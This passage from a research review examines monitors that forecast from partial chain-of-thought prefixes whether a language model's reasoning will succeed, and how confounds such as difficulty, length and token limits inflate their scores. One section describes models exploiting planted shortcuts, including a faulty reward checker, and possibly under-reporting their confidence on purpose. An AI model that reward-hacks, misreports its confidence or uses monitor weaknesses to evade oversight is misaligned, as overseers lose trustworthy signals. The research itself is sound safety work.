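This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a monitor gives a succeeding trace 0.95 and a failing one 0.90. The order is right, but the Brier score is a poor 0.41, because the monitor was almost certain that the failing trace would succeed. Changing the two forecasts to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers the Brier score to 0.16 without changing the order. A tracker fitted on past outcomes corrects overconfident scores in this way, but it can't add information about which trace is worse if the scores contain none.

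The tracker's probabilities were again closer than the raw score's to the success rates the researchers measured with rollouts. But their correlation with those rates was only 0.15 on the hardest MATH-500 problems, and about −0.11 on RIMO-N traces from DeepSeek-Qwen-14B. A monitor like this could give forecasts that are sensible on average and still be nearly useless for choosing which prefix to abandon.

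### Confidence that rises too early

Zhang and colleagues treat high confidence early in a trace as a warning sign, because a model that has found a shortcut can settle on an answer at once and write its reasoning afterwards.

They created three kinds of shortcut. In the first, the prompt gives the correct answer and attributes it to a Stanford professor. In the second, the question's index number is the correct answer, and the model learns to exploit this through reinforcement learning. In the third, training uses a faulty checker that also accepts any answer divisible by 5. A trace counts as a shortcut if its answer passes only with the hint or the faulty checker in place.

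After each step, the researchers force an answer and compute the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first answer token. Low entropy means the model has committed to an answer. They plot this commitment over the trace and use the area under the curve as the score, so an early rise gives a high score. The table gives AUROCs for how well entropy and four other confidence measures, each scored this way, separated shortcut traces from honest ones on maths problems with Qwen2.5-3B.

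| Confidence measure | Professor's hint | Hidden index hint | Faulty checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the forced answer | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |
| Agreement among eight forced answers | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Probability of the true answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 |
| Model's stated number | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |
| Model's "pass" or "not pass" | 0.283 | 0.437 | 0.467 |

Entropy does well in all three settings and takes about a tenth of the time needed for eight samples. It is less accurate on code problems, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.77. Stated confidence is unreliable. In five of its six results, the model expressed less confidence on shortcut traces than on honest ones, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it was deliberately under-reporting. In the two hint settings, though, the low confidence may just be accurate, because the model can't solve those questions without the hint.

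These results don't show that early confidence predicts a wrong answer. In both hint settings, every shortcut trace ends in the right answer by definition, so a method that predicts correctness shouldn't flag it. Computing the score also requires the whole trace. A developer could compute the area up to some step, but the paper doesn't test how early that would work.

### Is the monitor reading the question?

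A monitor can get a high AUROC just by telling hard questions from easy ones. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. A monitor that gives 0.9 to every attempt at the easy problem and 0.1 to every attempt at the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90 without reading any of the traces.

Bulut separates the two sources of success with a formula. AUROC compares pairs of one successful and one failed attempt. If λ is the share of these pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem, then

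AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

A monitor that receives only the question gives every attempt at it the same score, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. David's study collects only one attempt per problem, so λ is 0 and its result consists entirely of comparisons between problems.

David's figures show how well difficulty alone could predict correctness. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy half and 32.1% of the hard half, so a monitor given only the half each problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77. After four tokens the probe scored 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half, so it must use more than which half a problem came from. But problems also vary in difficulty within each half, and a probe can use that variation.

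Bulut rebuilt an early probe of this kind on public traces that include several attempts per problem. At four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 overall, close to David's figure, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. On that within-problem comparison, the probe was statistically indistinguishable from chance at all ten cuts. On about 192,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, Bulut also predicted each attempt's outcome from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. This gave an AUROC of 0.873 without using the trace.

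Bulut then ran a test with the analysis fixed in advance, using two small models and 17 held-out problems. Facts about the question alone gave an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen summaries of entropy, activations and similar signals from the first 512 tokens raised it to 0.85, with a 95% interval for the gain of −0.054 to +0.167. The interval includes both zero and a useful gain, so the test didn't find an early signal but doesn't rule one out.

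Other work fits this pattern. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used probes on activations from before the model had written anything, and predicted success with AUROCs above 0.7 in most settings. For coding agents, *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) found that a task difficulty score reached 0.92, while predictors based on the agent's actions reached 0.62 to 0.63.

Difficulty is a good reason to expect failure, and a developer could use it to send hard questions to a stronger model without needing a prefix. But difficulty alone is no reason to restart an attempt.

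### Trace length

Long traces fail more often, so a monitor may just be measuring length. Subhnil and colleagues checked this with a classifier that uses eleven features of the text, including the number and length of sentences and the frequency of backtracking. On hard maths problems, it reached an AUROC of 0.78 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.77 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Their activation probe reached 0.81 for both. The difference is statistically clear, but smaller than 0.05, the minimum they had decided in advance to count as real use of the activations.

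The probe also often failed to flag wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model. With a threshold of 0.5 on the completed trace, it missed 47% of the wrong answers whose traces looked recoverable at every point, and 81% of those whose traces stopped being recoverable at one particular step. None of the individual probes Subhnil and colleagues tried found that step better than a rule that guesses a late step from the length of the trace alone.

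Song and colleagues included length in their baselines from the start. On AIME, where shorter traces are more often correct, the tracker showed no gain over those baselines. The gain of 0.069 on the hardest MATH-500 problems is more convincing because the added classifier also took length as an input.

David's probe compares traces cut at the same number of tokens, so it can't use the length so far to make its predictions. Changes from one cut to the next are harder to interpret because only 566 of the 1,500 traces were long enough to reach the last cut, and those came mostly from hard problems. David attributes the probe's decline at later cuts to this change in the sample.

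### An answer already in the prefix

If the prefix already contains the answer, a monitor that predicts success may only be checking that answer, not forecasting whether the model will reach a correct one. Such a check can still be useful.

Kirin's audit shows how easily this goes unnoticed. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token, on synthetic logic questions with the options true, false and unknown. In an earlier version of the paper, Kirin cut each trace just before the line beginning "FINAL ANSWER" and described the resulting forecast as strictly pre-answer. On 510 new questions, adding the activations at that point to a baseline built from length and token confidence raised its AUROC by 0.095.

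Kirin then went back through those traces and withdrew the description. Of the 1,557 traces whose answers a program could parse, 871 (56%) had already stated the correct conclusion before the cut. The model had typically written something like "therefore, the statement is true" and then repeated it on the answer line.

The grade-school maths test in the same paper had a subtler leak. The test cut each chain of reasoning at the answer line or the first appearance of the correct number, whichever was earlier, to hide the answer from the probe. But this made the position of the cut depend on the label the probe was supposed to predict.

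Models can often give their answer well before the end of a trace. Belkhiter and colleagues forced models to answer after every step of correct traces, and the right answer first appeared about a third of the way through, on average. After that point, the models mostly stopped restating the problem and recalling definitions, and moved on to verification and conclusions. A monitor that watches for verification language could therefore be detecting that the model has finished solving the problem.

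How much a forced answer depends on the trace having already stated the answer varies by task. *Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave one model's partial traces to other models. On AIME problems, when a forced answer first became correct, the trace had already stated the answer in 94.5% of cases. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 64.4% of first correct forced answers came before the trace stated the answer, probably because the receiving models could often answer from their own knowledge. When the receiving models could keep reasoning on AIME problems, they were right before the trace stated the answer in 88% of cases. A wrong forced answer is therefore weak evidence that a maths trace is failing.

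Song and colleagues' text markers include "final answer", "answer is" and "boxed", and their main score comes from the end of the trace, so some of the gain of 0.110 may come from detecting whether and how the model committed to an answer. In Zhang and colleagues' two hint settings, the prompt already contains the answer.

### Failures caused by a token limit

When a trace hits its token limit before giving an answer, most scoring programs mark it wrong. The monitor then learns to predict which traces will run long, and a developer could fix many of those failures by raising the limit.

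Kirin found a large effect of this kind on grade-school maths. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct, while with 448 tokens, 94.2% of parseable answers were correct. The original procedure had wrongly marked 747 of 2,400 answers as incorrect. Bulut found that the effect depends on the model. On a set of problems that took some work, the small model Ministral-3 3B solved 0% from scratch with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192. Another small model, Gemma-4 E4B, stayed between 10% and 12%.

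David's limit of 512 tokens is very low for a reasoning model on competition problems. The success rates imply that Qwen3-8B failed on about 621 of the 1,500 problems. If the 566 traces that reached the last cut are also from that model, unfinished reasoning could explain up to about 90% of these failures. The probe would then mostly be predicting from the question whether the solution would be short.

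The limit may have affected Song and colleagues' best result too. DeepSeek-Qwen-7B got 71% of the hardest MATH-500 problems wrong, while the 14-billion-parameter version, which had a longer limit, got only 52% of the much harder AIME problems wrong. A tight limit would explain the smaller model's higher error rate on easier problems. But when the researchers reviewed 54 suspicious MATH-500 traces by hand, they recorded none that had hit the limit.

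### Two attempts at the same question

After the audit, Kirin designed a test that deals with most of these problems. The probe reads only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, so every prefix has the same length. Kirin chose the 48-token cutoff without looking at which answers were right. A program removes traces that state an answer by that point, and the test leaves out unfinished answers instead of counting them as wrong.

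On 599 fresh logic questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token confidence, so it could partly predict correctness before any answer appeared. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, the baseline also included six facts about the question and reached 0.681, about the same as the probe's 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain of 0.053 over the baseline just includes zero. One of the six facts was which option was correct. Kirin considers this a fair control because the activations at 48 tokens already carry that information, but a monitor wouldn't have it for a new question.

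Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so that the question's difficulty could not affect the comparison. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. This is the best evidence so far that an early prefix can contain information about whether a particular attempt will reach the right answer.

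The probe seems to use information about haste. In 78% of the pairs in the second set, the model committed to the wrong answer sooner than to the right one. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of those pairs but in only 52% of the rest, which is close to guessing. The activations weren't necessary either, since a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens got 75% of the held-out pairs right.

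The result has not yet carried over to other settings. On grade-school maths, Kirin's probe picked the right answer in 53% of pairs, and in 57% on a closely related version of the model. Both intervals include 50%. Bulut, using a probe trained specifically to compare attempts at the same problem, found only a small average signal, concentrated in three problems that the model rarely failed.

Song and colleagues' figure of 0.069 held up when checked against length and simpler uses of the same text, but it has not yet been tested by comparing traces of the same question. Their hardest MATH-500 set already has four traces for each question, so anyone with the data could run that comparison without generating anything new.

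## Sampling new continuations to see whether a prefix can still succeed

Researchers who can run the model can measure a prefix's chance of success instead of inferring it from the text or activations. They let the model write a trace without interference, cut it at several points, sample many new continuations from each cut, and count how many reach the known answer.

Sampling new continuations comes closer than any other method to measuring what a forecasting monitor is trying to predict, because each continuation directly tests whether the model will succeed from that prefix. It also doesn't require anyone to judge whether a step is valid.

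### How precise the counts are

If p is the true success chance, the share of successes among K independent continuations has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/K)

At p = 0.5 this gives the 0.125 mentioned earlier for 16 continuations, and 0.088 for 32, so the 95% range is roughly ±0.25 or ±0.17. Comparing two prefixes is harder. If the success chance falls from 0.6 to 0.4 between two cuts, 16 continuations at each give a difference with a standard error of 0.17, nearly as large as the drop. Even if the chance stayed at 0.5 across ten cuts, the highest and lowest of the ten estimates would differ by almost 0.4 on average, so a search for the biggest drop would find one even though the chance never changed.

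A prefix may still be able to succeed even if every sampled continuation fails. *REIN* (2026) shows that when all K continuations fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance of success is 1 − 0.05^(1/K), which is 17% for 16 continuations and 9% for 32. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this on 76 unfinished traces that had no success in eight new samples. With 64 samples, 28 of those traces had at least one success.

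Subhnil and colleagues therefore treat a failed trace as unrecoverable only from the point after which every cut has an estimated success rate of 0.1 or less. One success in 16 continuations is too few to exceed that threshold, and a prefix whose own batch did badly by chance still counts as recoverable if a later cut exceeds 0.1. But the rule can place the point too late. If the true success rate is 0.05 at each of ten later cuts and each gets eight continuations, there is a 98% chance that at least one of the 80 will succeed, and one success in eight is enough to exceed the threshold.

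### Why nobody monitors this way

Jeon and colleagues' design samples 16 continuations at each of ten cuts, or 160 per trace. The average cut leaves about half the trace to rewrite, so measuring one trace means generating roughly 80 times as much text as the trace contains. Finer measurements require far more. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) samples 64 continuations at each position to find single tokens at which the success chance suddenly drops. A 500-token solution could need 32,000 continuations, although the method stops once the success rate has stayed at zero for 20 tokens. These measurements pinpoint the token where the drop occurs, and resampling without that token can restore the model's performance.

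A live monitor also has no known answer to grade the continuations against. In practice, developers use these measurements to train and test monitors that need less compute.

### Successful traces are mostly safe by halfway

Hwang and Kim had two 7-billion-parameter models write one solution to each MATH-500 problem, always choosing the most probable next token. They then sampled 32 continuations from the first 50% and the first 75% of each solution. They measured late recovery as the share of correct solutions whose chance of success was still below 0.8 at the cutoff.

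| Share of solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions still below 0.8 at the 50% cut | 16.9% | 18.9% |
| Correct solutions still below 0.8 at the 75% cut | 7.1% | 8.6% |
| All solutions at 0.8 or above at the 50% cut | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| All solutions at 0.8 or above at the 75% cut | 82.2% | 84.4% |

So when these models got a problem right, success was usually likely by the halfway point. The term "late recovery" overstates some of the exceptions, because it includes prefixes with a success chance as high as 0.75, which have little to recover from. Sampling error also puts some prefixes on the wrong side of the 0.8 threshold. A prefix with a true success chance of 0.85 would score below 0.8 in about one in five batches of 32 continuations. Some of the safe prefixes may also have stated the answer already.

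These percentages describe only solutions that ended correctly, so they don't show how often a doubtful prefix succeeds. Elsewhere in the same paper, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 82.5% on MATH-500. If the solutions in this test did about as well, roughly half of the prefixes below 0.8 at the halfway point still led to a correct solution, as did about a third of those below 0.8 at the 75% cut. A monitor that stopped every trace below 0.8 would stop many that would have ended correctly.

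### Where failures begin

Zhu and colleagues used problems from two US competitions, the AMC and the AIME, and found that over 85% of failures began in the first 30% of the trace. Gemini 3 Pro labelled each paragraph as valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. In 43.5% of the failed traces, only one paragraph was invalid. The reasoning model's next-token entropy tended to spike where the failure began.

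The 30% figure is partly a result of measuring position as a percentage of the whole trace. An error in paragraph 20 falls at 50% of a 40-paragraph trace but at 20% of a 100-paragraph one. The failed traces continued long after the error, so their errors look earlier as percentages than as paragraph counts. A live monitor can use only the paragraph count, because the trace's final length isn't known yet.

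Restarting from the last valid paragraph rescued more than 20% of the failed traces, but a trace counted as rescued if even one continuation was correct. This test is lenient, since a prefix with a 2% chance of success per continuation would pass 18% of the time with ten continuations.

More surprisingly, in the remaining failures, up to 80%, no continuation succeeded even though the model had not yet made the error in question. Many of these questions were probably too hard for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so it would have failed even without that error. In those cases, flagging the error would have come too late to help, however early it appeared.

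One way to distinguish questions a model can't solve from bad luck is to use only questions it sometimes gets right. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) does this when testing recovery from misleading reasoning. It uses 131 MATH-500 questions that all five of its models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and samples 32 continuations from each of nine cut points in wrong solutions. Another way is to insert an error into a correct reasoning trace.

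### The drop along failed traces

Jeon and colleagues measured the success chance along failed traces that Qwen3-4B wrote for AIME 2026 problems. In the traces they plot, continuations from early prefixes often succeed, but the success rate later drops sharply and stays low. Some decline is inevitable because the success chance must reach zero by the end of a failed trace, even though it doesn't drift on average over all traces. The experiment shows that this decline can be abrupt, which suggests there is a particular stretch of text a monitor should try to catch.

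It is unclear how much of the drop comes from bad reasoning, because the 8,192-token limit left little room to finish after a late cut. In a timing test on AIME 2024, the same model used about 7,700 tokens per attempt, so many attempts must have come close to the limit or hit it. Doubling the limit raised average accuracy by more than 20 points without any correction. Many of the "failed" traces may therefore have been running out of space, and sound reasoning that needed more tokens would produce much the same curves.

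Some failures may not be settled even at the last step. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks which answer is most likely at each point in a trace. In some failed traces, the right answer is never the most likely one. In others, it is the most likely at first but not later. In a third group, it is still the most likely at the end, but the model happens to write a different answer. No monitor could reliably predict this last kind of failure from the prefix. Models with similar accuracy can differ considerably in how they succeed and fail.

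### Wrong answers that stay the same

*A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (Chu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a little more reasoning fixes a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B each generated four traces for each of 1,819 grade-school and competition maths problems. Every 256 tokens, the researchers forced an immediate answer. They also sampled four continuations of 256 tokens from the same point and forced an answer after each. Even with such short continuations, the experiment took 65 to 75 GPU-hours per model.

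On the held-out problems, a continuation corrected a wrong answer 26.6% of the time for Qwen3 and 18.9% for DeepSeek. It changed a right answer to a wrong one only 1.4% of the time for Qwen3 and 1.9% for DeepSeek.

Most wrong prefixes almost never led to a correction within 256 tokens, while a minority usually did. If every wrong answer from Qwen3 had the average 26.6% chance of correction, at least one of four continuations would succeed about 71% of the time, but the actual figure was 35.7%. For DeepSeek, the same calculation gives 57%, compared with an actual 26.0%. The results of three continuations predicted the result of the fourth with an AUROC of 0.94, although some of that predictive accuracy comes from differences between questions.

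The model's recent answers give a clue to which kind of prefix it is, and checking them takes little compute. On a subset of 200 problems, Chu and colleagues compared each wrong answer with up to four recent forced answers from the same trace. The table gives the share of continuations that corrected the answer, with 95% intervals.

| Recent answers that match the current wrong one | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
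|---|---|---|
| No earlier answer to compare | 48.1% (41.4–55.4) | 40.8% (33.2–48.8) |
| Fewer than half | 31.3% (23.1–42.2) | 27.9% (21.3–36.2) |
| At least half, but not all | 21.0% (15.5–27.9) | 18.7% (14.3–24.0) |
| All | 10.3% (6.2–17.2) | 5.4% (3.4–8.3) |

If a model is made to answer after its first 256 tokens, a wrong answer means little because the model has barely started. The model is much less likely to recover from a wrong answer that keeps coming back, though part of this difference may come from harder questions and later positions in the trace. After the researchers adjusted for these, the steadiness of the answer still helped predict recovery, but only modestly (AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.63).

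The 10.3% and 5.4% also don't measure the chance that the model ever recovers. Across all wrong answers in the 200-problem subset, doubling the continuation to 512 tokens raised the correction rate from 26.6% to 36.0% for Qwen3 and from 19.6% to 25.5% for DeepSeek. Over 80% of corrections were still right at each of the next four checks. But some recoveries may not have involved better reasoning. Among 100 wrong answers examined from each model, 6 of Qwen3's prefixes and 24 of DeepSeek's already contained the correct answer in a box, and the forced answer had failed to repeat it.

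This would be hard to use in live monitoring, when no one yet knows which steady answers are wrong. The study's counts imply that at least 85% of Qwen3's fully steady answers were right, and at least 80% of DeepSeek's. Steadiness is a reason to give up on a trace only if there is other evidence that the answer is wrong.

### Larger models at the three-quarter mark

All the models so far have at most 8 billion parameters. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test on five models with up to 120 billion. They cut each finished trace at 75%, sampled one new continuation, and checked whether it reached the same final answer. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and it adds only about a quarter to the compute used for a trace. The table shows how often two models from the same family repeated their answers.

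| Problems | GPT-OSS-20B, right answers | GPT-OSS-20B, wrong answers | GPT-OSS-120B, right answers | GPT-OSS-120B, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (maths) | 78.3% | 29.7% | 87.8% | 48.1% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 87.8% | 42.6% | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Brumo 2025 (maths) | 82.8% | 39.0% | 83.8% | 56.7% |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 55.4% | 14.0% | 66.0% | 22.3% |

The averages cover only problems that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so the gap isn't just due to some questions being easier than others. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, new continuations from three quarters of the way through a failing trace reached the same wrong answer less than half the time. Many failing traces could therefore still have ended in a different answer at that point, though that answer could also have been wrong.

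When repetition was used to rank attempts at the same problem, its AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. Most of the early signals in the previous section did little better than chance on that comparison. This test starts from a finished trace, so it helps in choosing between answers but gives no early warning.

### When failure becomes settled

The studies suggest that the point at which a chain of reasoning can no longer succeed depends on whether the model can solve the question. If it can't, failure is nearly certain before the first step, and the first error adds little information. If it can but makes an error, it seems able to recover for longer, often until it stops changing its answer. A monitor that reacts to the first error would therefore flag unsolvable questions later than necessary and flag many other attempts that could still succeed.

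How much of this carries over to current frontier models is unclear, because most of the measurements come from small open models with limits of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. A stronger model with a higher limit might correct more of its own mistakes, but it might also repeat them more consistently. GPT-OSS-120B repeated its wrong answers more often than GPT-OSS-20B on all four benchmarks, though perhaps only because the problems it still got wrong had more plausible wrong answers.

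Nearly all the problems are also mathematical, with one answer that a program can check. Even within maths, at least one of Qwen3's four continuations fixed a wrong answer in 54% of cases on grade-school problems, but in only 23% on the harder MATH-500. For agents, this method could overestimate the chance of success, because sampling a new continuation restores the text of a trace but not a file the agent has already deleted.

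## Planting errors to see whether they spread

Researchers can measure how much harm a mistake does by starting from a trace that ended correctly. They alter one step, delete everything after it and let the model continue. If the model then gives a wrong answer, the altered step is probably the cause, because the model had just solved the same question. A trace that failed on its own seldom shows how much harm a mistake did, because the model might have failed the question anyway.

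### Ignored, corrected or followed

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, sort the results into three types. Suppose a step reads "She buys 3 more apples. Total = 5 + 3 = 8", and the researchers change it to 7 more apples and a total of 12. The model can ignore the change and write that she has 8 apples. It can correct the error openly, by noting that she buys 3 apples in the problem. Or it can follow the error and answer 12.

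Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model without special training in long reasoning. They tested it on GSM8K (grade-school maths), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic, language and counting tasks), and kept the 7,691 questions it answered correctly in at least three steps. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an operator. On the other two, they used five kinds of misleading text, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer. The altered step came a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace. This produced 21,238 continuations.

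| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Error ignored | Error corrected openly | Error followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable, because it depends mainly on whether the final answer is wrong. Two annotators who labelled 500 continuations always agreed on which ones belonged in it. The split between "ignored" and "corrected" is much less certain. A language model assigned those labels, and when Jia and Mu tried four versions of its prompt, the share of the remaining continuations that it labelled "ignored" ranged from 4% to 89%. The annotators also relabelled 86 of 119 "corrected" continuations as "ignored", so open correction is probably rarer than the table suggests.

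The 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high, because the program that read the final answers sometimes picked up a stray letter "A" and marked a right answer wrong. In a small random sample, the annotators found that Gemma had followed the error in 6 of 25 BIG-Bench Hard continuations, while the program had counted 11. They found 4 of 27 on MMLU and none of 8 on GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks stays the same but the gap between them shrinks.

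### Task difficulty and type of error

GSM8K was the easiest benchmark and also the only one with numerical errors, so the low difficulty or the type of error could explain the 3.9%. Jia and Mu therefore planted misleading text in GSM8K solutions and false numbers in multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task. The table shows how often Gemma followed the error.

| Planted error | GSM8K (easy) | Multistep arithmetic (hard) |
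|---|---|---|
| False number or operator | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

False numbers and misleading text both spread more on the harder task. In a regression on all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and error type for 0.8%. These figures understate how much error type matters on hard arithmetic, where Gemma followed false numbers more than three times as often as misleading text. That result has little effect on the regression because only 939 of the continuations had false numbers in multistep arithmetic. On the logic and counting tasks, where Gemma needed the numbers less, false numbers spread slightly less than misleading text. So a false number seems to do most harm when the model has to calculate with it.

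The size of the error made almost no difference. On multistep arithmetic, Gemma followed 68% of errors that added 1 to a number and 66% of those that doubled it. On GSM8K both figures were about 6%.

The best evidence that difficulty matters comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of error were the same throughout. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where it normally gets 93% of questions right, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it gets 36% right. What counts as difficult also depends on the model. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), planted mathematical errors lowered accuracy by 18% on average. Small models had the largest drops, while Mistral Large's accuracy fell only from 97% to 89%.

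### A model trained to reason

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, another ordinary model, and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from the output of a model trained to reason at length. The table gives the share of errors each model followed, with its normal accuracy in brackets.

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
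| GSM8K | 3.9% (86.5%) | 12.4% (55.3%) | 5.1% (38.5%) |
| MMLU | 22.3% (74.8%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 2.7% (52.4%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 40.9% (57.9%) | 65.5% (40.1%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Llama fits the pattern, since it was less accurate than Gemma and followed more errors. The DeepSeek model is an exception, because it had the lowest accuracy on two of the three benchmarks but followed few errors on any of them. Jia and Mu think its training gave it a habit of checking its work.

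A simpler possibility is that the DeepSeek model took the right answer from its earlier thinking, if that was still in the prefix. The model thinks at length before writing out a solution, and Jia and Mu altered only the written solution. The sample was also much smaller, at 1,603 continuations, and included only solutions with at least four steps. A better test of reasoning training would plant the error inside the thinking, as some later experiments in this section do.

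### Is monitoring squeezed from both sides?

Jia and Mu argue that these results give monitors few chances to be useful. On easy tasks the model ignores errors in its own text, so a flag is usually a false alarm, and a trace without errors may be weak evidence of what produced the answer. On hard tasks the model follows errors, so a flag matters, but the monitor has to act before the model commits to an answer. They argue that the monitor has the least time on these hard tasks, where people need it most.

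A monitor can correctly flag a planted error and still raise a false alarm about the final answer. If a monitor caught every planted error on GSM8K and flagged nothing else, only 3.9% of its flags would come before a wrong answer. For false numbers in multistep arithmetic, the figure would be 64.5%. A developer who wants to stop traces that will end in a wrong answer would need to know how often errors spread on that task, as well as how good the monitor is at finding them.

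Traces on easy tasks still carry some signal about the answer. When Gemma ignored a planted error, it still had the question and all the earlier steps to work from, so the result shows only that it didn't depend on the altered step. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared the conclusion of the thinking with the final answer for four reasoning models on unaltered GSM8K questions. Both were right or both were wrong in at least 97% of cases. A monitor that can tell that the conclusion is wrong can therefore predict a wrong answer, even if the text doesn't cause the answer.

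Jia and Mu didn't measure how soon a model commits to an error, so the claim about time has no direct support. Their figures suggest the opposite for ordinary questions. The model followed the error 41.0% of the time when nine or more steps remained after the altered one, compared with 19.7% when one or two remained. The errors most likely to spread were therefore often those that left a monitor the most time to catch them. Time is a more serious concern with an agent that acts immediately after its mistake.

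A monitor would also raise fewer false alarms if it could predict which errors will spread. Jia and Mu trained a probe on Gemma's activations just before, at and just after the altered step, and it predicted whether Gemma would follow the error with an AUROC of 0.78. Some of that performance may come from detecting the kind of task. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had no effect on the outcome. A stronger intervention with eight directions changed about a quarter of the continuations that had followed an error.

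### Nine models that usually recover

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the thinking itself. They tested nine open reasoning models on 600 maths, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine could solve. At five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through each trace, they made one of seven changes:

- another model added a correct step;
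- another model paraphrased the whole trace so far;
- random characters made the latest step unreadable;
- a paragraph from Wikipedia replaced the latest step;
- another model added a wrong step;
- another model added a false mathematical fact;
- the opening of a trace on an unrelated topic replaced the latest step.

The original model then wrote eight continuations, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five ended correctly. Most models recovered almost every time. With changes at the 30% mark, the recovery rate was 65.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 94.0% for one with 8 billion and 99.3% for QwQ, which has 32 billion. Recovery depended much more on the model that continued the trace than on the one that began it. QwQ recovered in 97.1% of cases when it continued the smallest model's altered traces, while the smallest model recovered in 67.1% when it continued QwQ's.

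However, some of the planted errors may not have been errors. In the paper's example, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number N makes a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times N. The supposedly "wrong" step is 500 + N = 9N − 12, which is correct and leads directly to the answer, 64. A language model wrote these steps on request, and each one that is accidentally correct makes recovery look easier than it is.

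The models also needed extra text to recover. A wrong step lengthened the rest of the reasoning by 9% to 32% for eight of the nine models, and a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by 53% to 665% for all nine. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote more than 300% extra after every kind of change, even the addition of a correct step, so its extra length may have little to do with recovery. Under a tight token limit, some of these recoveries would have counted as failures.

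### Expressions of doubt

The models often wrote something like "Wait, that's not quite right" just after a change. Von Recum and colleagues had a language model classify the 20 sentences after each change and found that expressions of doubt rose sharply, then returned to normal within about five sentences. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The share of sentences expressing doubt after a change was slightly higher in traces that recovered than in those that didn't.

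Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The rewritten text expressed little doubt, and the model continued in the same confident style, with doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Seven of the nine models then wrote shorter traces, and paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it was supposed to preserve the meaning. The researchers conclude that doubt helps models recover. But paraphrasing rewrites everything up to the cut, so the drop in accuracy could be due to something else it removed.

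They tested the effect of doubt more directly by adding "Wait" after each change on the logic problems. This raised the recovery rate by about 1 percentage point or less after a wrong step or a false fact, where there was little room for improvement. The rate rose much more after the opening of an unrelated trace, by 20.5 points at the 10% mark and 6.7 points at the 90% mark. A prompt to reconsider seems to help most when the model has gone off topic.

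A monitor therefore can't tell from "wait" alone whether a model's reasoning is failing. A tracker like the one Song and colleagues built may learn that correction phrases are more common in failing traces, because hard questions lead to more of both. But the same phrase can also mark the point where a model recovers from an error.

Models recover less well from longer distractions. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) inserted the first fifth of a model's reasoning on one question into its reasoning on another. On maths questions that all 15 models could solve reliably, the average recovery rate was 74.9%. Skill at maths did not reliably predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest benchmark average, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

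### Do early or late errors do more harm?

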